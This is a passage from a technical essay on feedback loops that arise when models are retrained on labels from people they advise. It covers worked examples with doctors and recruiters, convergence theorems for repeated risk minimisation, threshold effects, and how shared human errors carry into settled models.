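Changing how people use the model moves the curve itself. Sühr and colleagues mention bonuses and explanations of the model's output as possible ways to do this. Suppose that better training raises the doctors' results by two points at every level of model quality. The three crossings move to 64, 73 and 94. Both attracting points rise by four, because each round adds two points and passes on half of the previous round's improvement. The dividing line drops below 74, so the hospital that was heading for 60 now reaches 94, a gain of 34 points from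 a two-point improvement that a single-round experiment might easily miss.

### When a better model leads to worse labels

The curve in this example never falls as the model improves, so a better first model never leads to a worse final result. That changes if people check less when the model is better. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show in *Delegation and Verification under AI* that workers' behavior can change suddenly even if they are perfectly rational. In their mathematical model, a worker does a task herself, hands it to an AI system, or hands it over and checks the output. Her payoff rises or falls in proportion to the share of tasks she hands over, so she does best by handing over all of them or none. A tiny improvement in the system can make her switch from one to the other.

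Their illustrative figures give the worker 8 units for a success and take away 6 for a failure, and she succeeds 75% of the time alone. Suppose that doing the task costs her 1.4 units of effort, and that she is so bad at spotting the system's errors that checking never pays. Working alone earns her

0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1.4 = 3.1.

If she hands the task to a system that is right with probability *p*, she earns 8*p* − 6(1 − *p*), which exceeds 3.1 once *p* is above 0.65. At that point the quality of her work drops from 75 to 65.

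Huang and colleagues keep the system fixed, but their model is easy to extend to a system that is retrained on the labels of the person it advises. If the first system is right 64% of the time, she ignores it and produces labels that are 75% right. The next system learns from those labels and is also right 75% of the time, so she starts to copy it and quality stays at 75%. If the first system is right 66% of the time, she copies it from the start and quality stays at 66%. The better first system therefore leaves the company nine percentage points worse off, although quality never falls from one system to the next in either case.

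In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans consider an employer who faces a trade-off between the reliability of an AI system and the effort of the people who use it. An employer who wants people to put in effort is more likely to cut investment in the system's reliability. In a retraining loop, the effect may not last. A deliberately weak first model can lead people to work carefully and produce good labels, but the next model learns from those labels and is no longer weak.

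This can make quality go up and down indefinitely. Suppose that doctors who distrust a model examine every patient thoroughly and get 90 out of 100 right, and that doctors who trust it decide on a first impression and get 70 right. Let *F*(*u*) be 90 for model qualities up to 75, fall in a straight line to 70 at a quality of 85, and stay at 70 beyond that. The curve crosses the 45-degree line once, at 80, but only a model that starts exactly at this stable point will stay there. A first model at 81 produces labels of quality 78, and the following rounds give 84, 72, 90 and 70, after which quality alternates between 90 and 70. The company could again miss this, because the doctors agree with the model on 80% of patients both when they correct 20 of its errors in one round and when they replace 20 of its right answers with wrong ones in the next.

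Sühr and colleagues correctly remark that a continuous curve has at least one stable point, but a path may never reach one. Du notes in *A Simple Proof of Sharkovsky's Theorem* that every path of a continuous curve on a closed interval converges to a stable point if and only if no path alternates forever between two values. A rising curve always meets this condition. If quality goes up in one round, the better model produces labels at least as good in the next, so the path never reverses direction.

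Du also gives a sufficient condition for an alternating path to exist. There must be two models, one better than the other, such that people using the worse model do at least as well as the better model does alone, and people using the better model do no better than the worse model does alone. In the invented example, models at 70 and 90 meet this condition.

The models with 75% and 85% accuracy in Dell'Acqua's experiment do not meet Du's condition. To meet it, recruiters with the weaker model would have had to be right 85% of the time, but they were right only 75% of the time. Results for three models cannot rule out alternation elsewhere on the curve, but the curve is almost flat between 75% and 85%. Taken at face value, the results instead suggest that a firm that started with the near-perfect model and retrained on its recruiters' decisions would have a model with 85% accuracy after one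 round and 74% after two, and would probably settle near there. This is an extrapolation from one session, with recruiters who knew how accurate their model was.

Less checking cannot by itself produce alternation. In both Dell'Acqua's theory and that of Huang and colleagues, someone who skips the check copies the model, so the curve can fall to the line but not cross it. It can cross only if people overrule right recommendations more often than wrong ones. The recruiters with the 85% model did this, but far too mildly to set off a cycle.

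Keeping old labels can also stop the cycle. Suppose the company trains each model on an equal mix of the last training set and the new labels, and the model's quality is the average of the two. With the same curve, a first model at 81 is followed by models at 79.5 and 80.25, and quality settles at 80. The linear retraining rule that Hardt studies behaves similarly. Each round multiplies the model's distance from its stable point by a fixed number, and if that number is negative, successive models land on opposite sides of the point.

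### What a single number leaves out

The curve assigns one result to each level of quality, but doctors can react very differently to two equally good models. Suppose two models are each right 80 times in 100. One makes absurd errors, such as suggesting bronchitis for a broken wrist, and the doctors correct nearly all of them. The other confuses bronchitis with early pneumonia, and the doctors correct hardly any. *F*(80) would then have to be close to both 100 and 80. Sühr and colleagues write the human gain as *δ<sub>M</sub>*, a separate quantity for each model *M*, but then treat the curve as a function of quality alone.

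Models may also differ in how well their confidence matches the user's. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) suggests, from theory and experiments, that people may learn to use a model well more easily when the two are better aligned. The paper assumes that the user always finds out the right answer afterwards, but the doctors in the diagnosis loop do not.

Retraining makes the problem worse because it changes which errors are left. Suppose a model makes ten absurd errors and ten subtle ones in 100 cases, and the doctors correct only the absurd ones. The next model gets 90 cases right, but all its remaining errors are subtle, so the doctors cannot improve it. Another supplier's model that also gets 90 right might make ten absurd errors, which the same doctors would correct. An experimenter who tested the supplier's model would conclude that the loop still improves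 models at 90, although the hospital's own model has stopped improving. Sühr and colleagues estimated a curve from people solving a packing puzzle, and their estimate is open to this objection because the models they tested had not been trained on people's decisions.

The argument for collaborative improvement mostly still holds. If people never do worse than any model they receive, quality cannot fall, whatever kinds of errors the models make, and the limit on the number of rises still applies. But one round without a rise no longer means the process has finished. At Hospital C, for example, the errors kept changing while the average stayed the same. After several such rounds, the model may be making a different kind of error, which the doctors handle better or worse, and quality can start to change again.

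Sühr and colleagues write that a stable point also fixes the distribution of the labels if every case has a single correct answer. This is true at maximum quality, where every label must be correct. At lower quality, the distribution can still change because errors can move from one patient to another.

The framework also uses the same curve in every round, which assumes that people respond to a model of a given quality in the same way in the first year and the fifth. The hospital radiologists changed how they responded, coming to reject far fewer of the clots the software flagged. If people's habits change, the curve and its stable points move, and a path may have to follow a moving stable point.

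### When the next model learns the labels imperfectly

No real model reproduces its labels exactly. In an appendix, Sühr and colleagues account for this by tilting the 45-degree line. If a new model is worse than the labels it learned from, the line becomes steeper, and the sideways move on the graph ends further to the left. A model that is better than its labels has the opposite effect.

A model can be more accurate than its labels if training averages out individual errors, as it might for the radiologists. Suppose doctors enter the right diagnosis for a certain type of patient 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated. The majority of any three doctors is right about 90% of the time, and a model that learns the most common answer from many doctors will be right even more often.

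When the model is worse than its labels, people may improve on every model they receive and still see quality decline. If the doctors raise quality from 80 to 82 and training then loses three points, the next model is at 79. Sühr and colleagues point out that this case behaves like collaborative harm even though the doctors are helping. They conclude that quality settles if learning always raises it from round to round, or always lowers it. They do not work through a curve with several crossings, where small losses in training can have large effects.

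Take the curve with crossings at 60, 75 and 90 again, and suppose that each new model achieves only a fixed share of the quality of its labels:

| Share of label quality that the model achieves | Lower attracting point | Dividing line | Upper attracting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| 95% | 54.3 | 79.2 | 81.4 |
| 94% | 53.2 | none | none |

(The figures are for the quality of the model. The labels are slightly better.)

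A loss of 5% lowers the upper attracting point by almost nine points, to just above the dividing line. With a loss of 6%, the upper attracting point and the dividing line both disappear, because the tilted line now passes above that part of the curve, and retraining leads to 53 from any first model.

With the 6% loss, a model that starts at 90 drops to 84.6, then 82.1, and then declines more slowly as it nears 80, where the curve almost touches the line. For six rounds in a row it loses less than a point each time, so the company would have trouble noticing that the process hasn't settled. After that the losses grow again, and the model falls to 53.

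## Under what conditions does repeated retraining converge?

In the invented hospitals, retraining could settle in different places depending on the first model, or alternate forever. Perdomo and colleagues looked for conditions that rule out both. Their theory tracks the model itself rather than its average quality, so in this section a *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged.

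### Stable models and optimal models

A model's parameters, *θ*, are the numbers that training adjusts. The *distribution map* *D* assigns to each *θ* the distribution *D*(*θ*) of the data that the company collects while it uses that model. In the diagnosis loop, these data are patients' notes paired with the diagnoses that doctors enter. The map has to stay fixed, meaning that the same model leads to the same distribution of data whenever the company deploys it. This condition would fail for the hospital radiologists who came to reject fewer flagged clots, even if the software stayed the same.

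A *loss* *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) is the penalty that model *θ* receives on a record *z*, such as the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded value. *Repeated risk minimisation* is the theory's name for idealised retraining:

*θ*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = the *θ* with the lowest average *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) on data from *D*(*θ*<sub>*t*</sub>).

A model is *performatively stable* if, on the data it produces, no other model has a lower loss. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower loss when each is judged on the data it produces.

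Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two can differ. The same mathematics applies to a clinic where half the patients have a cough. The model gives coughing patients a probability of bronchitis of 0.5 + *θ* and the others 0.5 − *θ*. When the model predicts 50% for everyone, doctors record bronchitis for 70% of coughing patients, and each percentage point added to the prediction for these patients raises that share by 0.2 points. (The figures for the other patients mirror these.) If the first model predicts 50% for coughing patients, successive rounds of retraining produce predictions of 70%, 74% and 74.8%, which approach 75%. When the model predicts 75%, doctors record bronchitis for 75% of coughing patients, so the model is stable. Its average squared error is 0.1875.

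The optimal model predicts 83.3%. Doctors who use it record bronchitis for only 76.7% of coughing patients, so its prediction is too high even for the records it influences. Its squared error is still lower, at 0.1833, because the high prediction makes the doctors' entries more uniform and easier to predict. Retraining would replace it with a model that predicts 76.7%, and later versions would move back toward 75%.

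### The theorem and why it holds

In the theorem, Perdomo and colleagues measure how far apart two sets of data are with the *Wasserstein distance*, also called the earth mover's distance. It is the least work needed to turn one pile of earth into another, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. Suppose doctors using one model record a skeletal age of 10 years for each of 100 children, but using another model they record 12 for 30 of the children and 10 for the rest. Turning the first set of records into the second means moving 30% of them by two years, so the distance is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 years.

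The theorem has three assumptions:

- The distribution map is *L*-sensitive. If two models differ by a distance *d* in their parameters, their data differ by at most *Ld* in Wasserstein distance. (Perdomo and colleagues write *ε* for *L*.)
- The loss is *β*-jointly smooth. Its slope with respect to the parameters changes by at most *β* times any change in the parameters or in the data.
- The loss is *γ*-strongly convex. Plotted against the parameters, it is a bowl that curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative *γ*.

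Write *G*(*θ*) for the model that retraining produces from the data of model *θ*. Then for any two models,

‖*G*(*θ*) − *G*(*θ*′)‖ ≤ *ρ* ‖*θ* − *θ*′‖, where *ρ* = *Lβ*/*γ*.

If *ρ* is less than 1, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any first model. Starting at a distance *d*<sub>0</sub> from the stable point, retraining comes within *d* of it in at most log(*d*<sub>0</sub>/*d*) / (1 − *ρ*) rounds, rounded up.

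The proof starts with two models a distance *d* apart. Their data differ by at most *Ld*, so the slope of the average loss at any given point differs by at most *βLd* between the two datasets. The first dataset's loss has zero slope at its minimum, so the second's slope there is at most *βLd*. Because the second loss has curvature of at least *γ*, its own minimum is at most *βLd*/*γ* away. (The argument about slopes changes slightly at the edge of the permitted range, but the conclusion is the same.) One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most *ρ* = *βL*/*γ*, and if *ρ* is below 1, repeated rounds shrink that distance towards zero. In the clinic example, *β* and *γ* are both 2 and *L* is 0.2, so *ρ* is 0.2 and each round removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to 75%.

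The condition is similar to requiring the quality curve to be flatter than the 45-degree line everywhere, so that it can cross the line only once. The curve for the hospital with stable points at 60, 75 and 90 was steeper than the line in the middle.

Convergence can still be slow. When *ρ* is 0.5, fourteen rounds are enough to reduce the distance to the stable point a thousandfold. When *ρ* is 0.99, the bound is 691 rounds, or more than 57 years of monthly retraining. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining reaches the stable point only in the infinite limit, so practitioners stop when an update falls below some threshold. This rule is less reliable when *ρ* is close to 1. By the theorem, the distance remaining after an update of size *s* is at most *sρ*/(1 − *ρ*), which equals *s* when *ρ* is 0.5 and 99*s* when *ρ* is 0.99.

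The theorem also assumes unlimited data in every round. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable point with high probability if *ρ* is below one half. Their proof requires a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of quantities in each record, so it offers little practical guidance for patients' notes.

### What happens when an assumption fails

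Suppose a model outputs one number between 0 and 1, people respond by recording 1 minus that number, and the loss is squared error. Then *ρ* is 1. If the first model outputs 0.2, the labels are 0.8, so the next model outputs 0.8 and its labels are 0.2. The outputs keep alternating between these two values. The stable point is 0.5, but retraining reaches it only if the first model outputs 0.5.

If the loss lacks the bowl shape, retraining may not converge even when the model's influence is weak. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the parameter *θ* lies between −1 and 1, the label is *Lθ*, and the loss is *β* times the label times *θ*. For fixed labels, this loss is a straight line in *θ*, so the best model is at one end of the range. If the labels are positive, the best *θ* is −1, which makes the next labels negative, and the best *θ* is then 1. Retraining jumps between the two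 ends however small *L* is, unless it starts at exactly 0.

Another of their examples has no stable point. People record 0 if the model's output is at least 0.5 and 1 if it is lower. If the model outputs 0, people record 1, and retraining on those labels raises the output to 1, which leads people to record 0 again. The optimal model, which has the smallest possible error, outputs 0.5, but people then record only 0s, so the next round of retraining lowers the output to 0.

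The condition guarantees convergence, but retraining sometimes converges without it. In a simulation with 18,357 real loan records, Perdomo and colleagues had imaginary applicants adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, so that the bank's model would rate them as more creditworthy. Retraining diverged for large values of the sensitivity and converged in a few rounds for small ones, only one of which, 0.01, met the theorem's condition.

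If the influence is weak, the stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that

‖*θ*<sub>optimal</sub> − *θ*<sub>stable</sub>‖ ≤ 2*L<sub>z</sub>L*/*γ*,

where *L<sub>z</sub>* limits how fast the loss changes when a record changes. For the clinic the bound is 0.4, while the real gap is 0.083. The bound matters because the optimal model is usually harder to find. Even when retraining is certain to converge, a model's loss on its own data can be a hill instead of a bowl when plotted against the parameters, and a search that moves downhill can then end on the wrong side.

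### Do people respond smoothly enough?

Many systems issue an alert when a score reaches a threshold. Suppose software warns of pneumonia when its estimate reaches 50%. For a certain group of patients, doctors record pneumonia in 30% of cases without the alert and 60% with it. If 1,000 such patients all have a score of 49.9%, raising every score by 0.2 percentage points adds 300 pneumonia diagnoses to the records. An even smaller update could have the same effect if the scores were closer to 50%, so no finite *L* would be large enough.

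In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the continuity assumption "provably false in many practical applications". They argue that the distribution map becomes discontinuous whenever people act on a threshold, as when doctors treat patients who score above a cut-off. This claim is right for patients who share a score but too broad for a population with varied scores. If the scores of the 1,000 patients were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the same update would move two patients across the cut-off and change 0.6 diagnoses on average. The sensitivity to such a shift is the density of scores at the cut-off times the jump in the recording rate, here 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. If half the patients had scores spread evenly across a band two percentage points wide around the cut-off, the sensitivity would be 7.5. Whether an alert breaks the condition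 therefore depends on how many patients score near the cut-off, which a hospital can count.

The direction of the jump matters too. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite a study of public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cut-off were much more likely to graduate than those above it, because schools often give extra help to pupils below such a line. A model retrained on these outcomes would raise its predictions for the pupils who got help, and they might then lose it, starting an endless alternation. A diagnostic alert has the opposite effect, raising recorded disease in groups scored above the cut-off. If the cut-off is 50%, a group scored at 49.9% gets no alert, its doctors record pneumonia for 30%, and the next model scores the group at 30%. The same group scored at 50.1% would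 end up at 60%. Retraining settles at once in both cases, but a difference of 0.2 percentage points in the first score doubles the recorded rate of pneumonia.

Jessica Hullman (2021), in *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, gives a different reason to doubt the condition. If an updated model's predictions conflict with what users have come to expect, they may lose trust in it and make every decision themselves, even if the update was small and made the model more accurate. She presents this as a hunch based on research into human-AI teams and does not measure it. If she is right, the theory has a problem beyond a large *L*, because the labels would depend on the previous model as well as the current one. Hullman points to later work that lets the data depend on the previous state.

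### Weaker assumptions and harder cases

The original theorem does not cover neural networks because their loss is not strongly convex (bowl-shaped) in their parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) avoid this problem by analyzing predictions instead of parameters. Two networks with very different parameters can give the same suggestions, and a doctor sees only the suggestions. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, whatever kind of network produced it.

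Retraining then converges if √(*CL*) × *M*/*γ* is below 1. *M* is the steepest slope of the loss, *C* limits how far deployment can change the mix of cases, and *L* now relates the change in the data to the squared change in the predictions. The result strictly requires that any average of two permitted prediction functions is also permitted, which is not generally true of a fixed-size network. For a network that can come close to the ideal predictions, Mofakhami and colleagues prove convergence to a small region around the stable predictions if the influence is half as strong.

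The theorem of Mofakhami and colleagues requires a stricter measure of change in the data, the *χ² divergence*. It is infinite if one model leads to a kind of record that never occurs under the other, however similar that record is to ones that do occur. They show that the Wasserstein distance would not guarantee convergence here, using an example in which retraining alternates between two models for any value of the sensitivity. They also simulated loan applicants who change their answers if a small neural network seems likely to reject them. Retraining converged at the two weaker levels of influence, for which the theorem guarantees it. They leave reactions to decisions, rather than to predictions, for future work, so whether retraining converges with alerts remains an open problem.

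When the model's influence is stronger, retraining may fail because a stable model is hard for any method to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable model becomes *PPAD-hard* once *ρ* is slightly above 1. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which computer scientists doubt any fast method can do. The result holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the model. It applies to worst cases with many parameters, so a particular clinic's problem may still be easy.

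Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. The company keeps its successive models and picks one at random for each patient. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower loss on the data the mixture produces. They prove that if the loss is convex, many ordinary training methods lead to a stable mixture however people respond. In the example where people record 0 or 1 depending on a cut-off of 0.5, a company that retrains on all past labels receives zeros and ones in turn, and its successive models approach 0.5 instead of jumping between 0 and 1.

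The number of models a company must deploy grows quickly with the precision it wants. The method in Farina and Perdomo's paper on minimal deployments reduces this number to roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the precision. A model with ten parameters then needs far fewer deployments, but one with a million still needs on the order of a million. If *ρ* is at most 1, the company can average the parameters of the models in the mixture that this method returns to get one stable model.

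### A signal that survives strong feedback

Hardt reaches a convergence result for strong influence by assuming more about its form. Part of the outcome does not depend on the model, and the rest is proportional to the model's prediction. His example is a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. They watch good videos for longer, but they also watch what the platform displays prominently, and the platform displays videos with high predictions. If *f<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) is the prediction for video *x* in round *t*, the average watch time is

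*a f\**(*x*) + *b f<sub>t</sub>*(*x*).

Hardt calls *f\** the *stable signal*, here the quality of the video. The number *a* is its strength and *b* is the strength of the feedback. (He writes *α* and *β*, but *β* already stands for smoothness above.)

Retraining minimises the squared error plus a penalty *r* times the squared prediction. Adding such a penalty is called *regularisation*, and engineers normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise. For a video with average watch time *m*, the best prediction *v* minimises (*v* − *m*)² + *rv*², which gives *v* = *m*/(1 + *r*). Each round therefore follows the recursion

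*f*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (*a f\** + *b f<sub>t</sub>*) / (1 + *r*).

Setting *f*<sub>*t*+1</sub> equal to *f<sub>t</sub>* gives the fixed point *a f\**/(1 + *r* − *b*). Each round multiplies the distance from this point by *b*/(1 + *r*), so retraining converges whenever *b* lies between −(1 + *r*) and 1 + *r*. The result still holds if deployment also changes which videos people see, as long as every video still appears.

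Suppose two videos have qualities worth 4 and 2 minutes, and *a* = 1. The first model estimates them at 2 and 6 minutes, which puts them in the wrong order.

| Feedback and penalty | Video (quality) | First model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.5, *r* = 0 | A (4) | 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 7.25 | 7.63 | 8 |
| | B (2) | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.25 | 4.13 | 4 |
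| *b* = 1.5, *r* = 0 | A (4) | 2 | 7 | 14.5 | 25.75 | 42.63 | grows forever |
| | B (2) | 6 | 11 | 18.5 | 29.75 | 46.63 | grows forever |
| *b* = 1.5, *r* = 2 | A (4) | 2 | 2.33 | 2.5 | 2.58 | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| | B (2) | 6 | 3.67 | 2.5 | 1.92 | 1.63 | 1.33 |

With weak feedback, retraining corrects the order, although each prediction settles at twice the video's quality. With strong feedback and no penalty, the predictions grow without limit and the worse video stays ahead. Adding the penalty makes the predictions converge in the right order, with video A's again exactly twice video B's. The settled model is useful for ranking videos but badly underestimates watch time, predicting 2.67 minutes for a video that people watch for 4 + 1.5 × 2.67 = 8 minutes.

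Anagnostides and colleagues warn that forcing convergence with a stronger penalty can eliminate the meaningful stable points. This applies only partly to Hardt's model, where the penalty changes the level of the predictions but keeps their proportions. Someone who knows *b* can therefore calculate the unpenalised stable point, *a f\**/(1 − *b*), from the penalised one. When *b* is 1.5, however, the unpenalised point predicts watch times of −8 minutes for video A and −4 for video B. It satisfies the definition of stability, but watch times cannot be negative, and it ranks the worse video first. When feedback is strong, the penalised model is more useful than the unpenalised one.

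The feedback strength can be calculated from two updates. The constant part *a f\** cancels when one round's equation is subtracted from the next, so each update is *b*/(1 + *r*) times the one before. In the first case in the table, video A's prediction moves from 2 to 5 and then to 6.5, so *b* = 1.5/3 = 0.5. The signal is then 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 4, and the stable point is 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8. The platform could deploy that prediction at once and skip the remaining rounds. With many videos, Hardt combines their updates into one estimate:

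*b* = (1 + *r*) × ⟨*f*<sub>*t*+2</sub> − *f*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, *f*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *f<sub>t</sub>*⟩ / ‖*f*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *f<sub>t</sub>*‖²,

where the angle brackets mean the average product over all videos and the double bars squared mean the average square.

The shortcut can mislead if conditions change between the two updates. Suppose the value of video A's quality rises from 4 to 4.6 minutes, perhaps because its subject is in the news. The third version then predicts 7.1 minutes instead of 6.5. The platform would estimate *b* at 2.1/3 = 0.7 and the stable point at 12 minutes, but the actual stable point is 9.2. Convergence is more robust to such changes. Hardt shows that if the feedback always stays below 1 + *r* in size by some margin, the influence of the first model still fades, although the predictions may keep moving with the surroundings.

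Retraining can settle on the wrong ranking if the feedback is stronger for some cases than for others. Hardt allows *b* to differ between cases, which makes the unpenalised stable prediction *a f\**(*x*)/(1 − *b*(*x*)). If display has no effect on video A and a strength of 0.8 on video B, the predictions settle at 4 and 10 minutes, and the worse video is permanently ranked above the better one. A doctor who follows software more readily on faint shadows than on clear ones could cause the same kind of distortion.

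For a platform that needs only a ranking, Hardt proposes rescaling all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of using the penalty. If the feedback is positive and equally strong everywhere, the predictions then converge to the signal's direction however strong the feedback is, unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction. When display accounts for 90% of clicks and quality for 10%, each round reduces the misalignment (the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the signal) by at least a tenth, so it falls to a tenth of its initial value within 22 rounds.

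### Loss against the labels

All these results measure a model's loss against the data that deployment produces. On the video platform, those data are real watch times. In the diagnosis loop, they are the doctors' entries. The signal in those entries that does not depend on the model may be the patient's disease or a mistake that every doctor makes. Hardt's recursion applies to people who average their own view with the model's advice, but it recovers their view whether it is right or wrong.

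*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework does not include the case in which nobody deploys a model, so it cannot define the effect of deploying one.

In the clinic example, suppose that 60% of the coughing patients have bronchitis, but doctors record it for 70% of the coughing patients when the model predicts 50% for everyone. The stable model predicts 75%. The performatively optimal model, which has the lowest loss, predicts 83.3% and is the furthest of the three from the truth. If the true share were 90%, all three models would have the same losses as before, but the optimal one would be the closest to the truth.

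## Whose errors does the settled model carry?

Retraining fits each model to the labels, so a settled model can reproduce any error in them. Those errors may come from the doctors' own habits, from faults in the first model or from the training procedure. A small linear model, meant only as an illustration and using invented figures, helps to separate these sources. In it, a *stable point* is a state in which the model's average error no longer changes.

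### How the people's error replaces the first model's

Suppose doctors estimate from scans what percentage of a patient's lung is damaged. Let *h* be their *shared error*, the amount by which they overestimate on average without the software, and let *m<sub>t</sub>* be the model's average error in round *t*. If the doctors' weight on advice is *w*, perfect learning gives the next model an average error of

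*m*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (1 − *w*)*h* + *w m<sub>t</sub>*.

(This is Hardt's recursion, with (1 − *w*)*h* as the part that does not depend on the model and *w* as the strength of the feedback.)

Let the doctors overestimate by 10 points and have a weight on advice of 0.6. The company starts with a perfect model, perhaps from a supplier that had tissue samples to check against. The first labels are 4 points too high, so the second model is too. The doctors then pull the estimates up again, and the next two models have errors of 6.4 and 7.84. In general,

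*m<sub>t</sub>* = *h* + *w<sup>t</sup>*(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *h*),

so each round closes 40% of the gap between the model and the doctors, and the model's error tends to 10. The company ends up with a model that is no better than its doctors were alone. If it had kept the perfect model and never retrained, the labels would have stayed only 4 points too high.

A very bad first model has no lasting effect either. If it overestimates by 30 points, its successors overestimate by 22, 17.2 and 14.3, approaching the same 10. The doctors' trust in the model affects only how fast the error approaches 10. With a weight of 0.9, the error that started at zero is 6.5 after ten rounds instead of 9.9. The first model's error affects the final one only if the doctors copy the model outright. If the company trained its first model on unassisted labels, the error starts at 10 and stays there.

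Keeping old labels greatly slows the process. Hardt works this out for language models that train on a growing pool of real and generated text, and the same arithmetic applies here. Suppose the company has the perfect first model's training data, which contains as many records as one round produces, and trains each new model on everything collected so far. The error is then 5.8 after ten rounds and 8.2 after a hundred. It still tends to 10, because the accurate records make up a shrinking share of the pool.

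### When the people's own judgement moves too

So far the doctors' unassisted judgement has stayed the same. With carry-over, their own error moves a share *c* of the way towards the model's error in each round:

*h*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *h<sub>t</sub>* + *c*(*m<sub>t</sub>* − *h<sub>t</sub>*).

With *c* = 0.1, the doctors' error goes from 10 to 9, 8.5 and 8.25, while the model's goes from 0 to 4, 6 and 7. Each round multiplies the gap between them by *w* − *c*, which halves it, and both errors converge to 8.

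The meeting point follows from a quantity that stays constant throughout, (1 − *w*)*h<sub>t</sub>* + *c m<sub>t</sub>*. At the start it is 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 4, and after one round it is 0.4 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 4. Once the two errors are equal, it is (1 − *w* + *c*) times their common value, so

limit = ((1 − *w*)*h*<sub>0</sub> + *c m*<sub>0</sub>) / ((1 − *w*) + *c*) = 4 / 0.5 = 8.

The first model now permanently affects the final error, with a weight of one fifth, and the doctors' original habit carries the remaining weight. This helps a company whose first model is good, but a first model that overestimates by 30 points would leave both the doctors and the later model overestimating by 14. The more the doctors rely on the software, the more the quality of the first model matters. With a weight on advice of 0.9, the first model and the doctors' habit count equally, and a perfect first model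 brings the final error down to 5 points.

The exact limit depends on timing, and is 7.8 if the doctors' judgement shifts before they record a round's labels instead of after. The assumption that the shift is permanent matters more. If the doctors also drift back towards their original habit by 5% of the distance each round, both errors return to 10, and the remaining distance eventually halves about every 17 rounds. If they instead drift towards the truth by the same 5%, because they sometimes learn how damaged a lung was, both errors fall to zero at that pace.

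The version with carry-over is a two-member case, with doctors and software, of a model of opinion pooling that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In his model, the members of a group repeatedly replace their opinions with weighted averages of everyone's. Under mild conditions they reach a consensus, which is a weighted average of their initial opinions. Without carry-over, the doctors' own judgments stay fixed and the software's predictions converge to them.

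*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) extends DeGroot's model to a whole population with an AI system that trains on people's current beliefs and shows them its output. The people receive no outside information after the start, so their consensus can only be a better or worse mixture of their initial beliefs. The paper measures how far that consensus is from an efficient benchmark, with and without the AI system. The lung example has the same limitation even though new scans arrive in every round, because the true damage appears in neither equation.

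### When training enlarges the error

Training can also make a shared error larger. Let *k* be the factor by which it does so, so that

*m*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *k*((1 − *w*)*h<sub>t</sub>* + *w m<sub>t</sub>*).

With *k* = 1.2 and no carry-over, the model's error settles at *k*(1 − *w*)*h* / (1 − *kw*) = 4.8 / 0.28, or about 17.1. As a check, doctors whose own error is 10, advised by a model whose error is 17.1, produce labels that are 14.3 points too high, and 1.2 times 14.3 is again about 17.1. Enlarging the error by 20% each round therefore raises the final error by 71%. The formula holds only while *kw* is below 1. Otherwise, the model's error grows without limit, even though the doctors' own judgement never changes.

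With carry-over, the only stable point is zero error. The doctors' error moves towards the model's, and training then pushes the model's error above theirs again. In the long run, both errors grow by 4.7% each round.

| Model's average error | First model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 0 | 4 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
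| Carry-over, *c* = 0.1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8 |
| Enlargement, *k* = 1.2 | 0 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| Both | 0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 11.1 | 16.0 | grows to the end of the scale |

The model in the last row is no worse than the one above it until round 11, because the perfect first model has improved the doctors' own judgement. An estimate for a patient with 20% damage can be at most 80 points too high, and the last row's model reaches that limit in round 46.

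### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The linear model tracks only average errors. Individual doctors also make their own errors, which partly cancel out in training. Suppose each doctor's estimates scatter around the shared overestimate of 10 points with a standard deviation of 15. A typical unassisted estimate is then off by √(10² + 15²), or about 18 points. A model that learns the average of many doctors' estimates for similar scans is off by only 10 points, so it is more accurate than the typical doctor who labelled its data but keeps all of their shared error.

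Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out in *Transcendence* when a model that imitates several experts can beat the best of them. If the model gives each answer as often as the experts do, it is exactly as good as their average, so it cannot beat the best expert. If it instead always gives their most common answer, it takes a majority vote, which can be right even when each expert often errs. In a generative model, a setting called temperature controls the choice between the two. At a temperature near zero, the model nearly always outputs its most probable answer.

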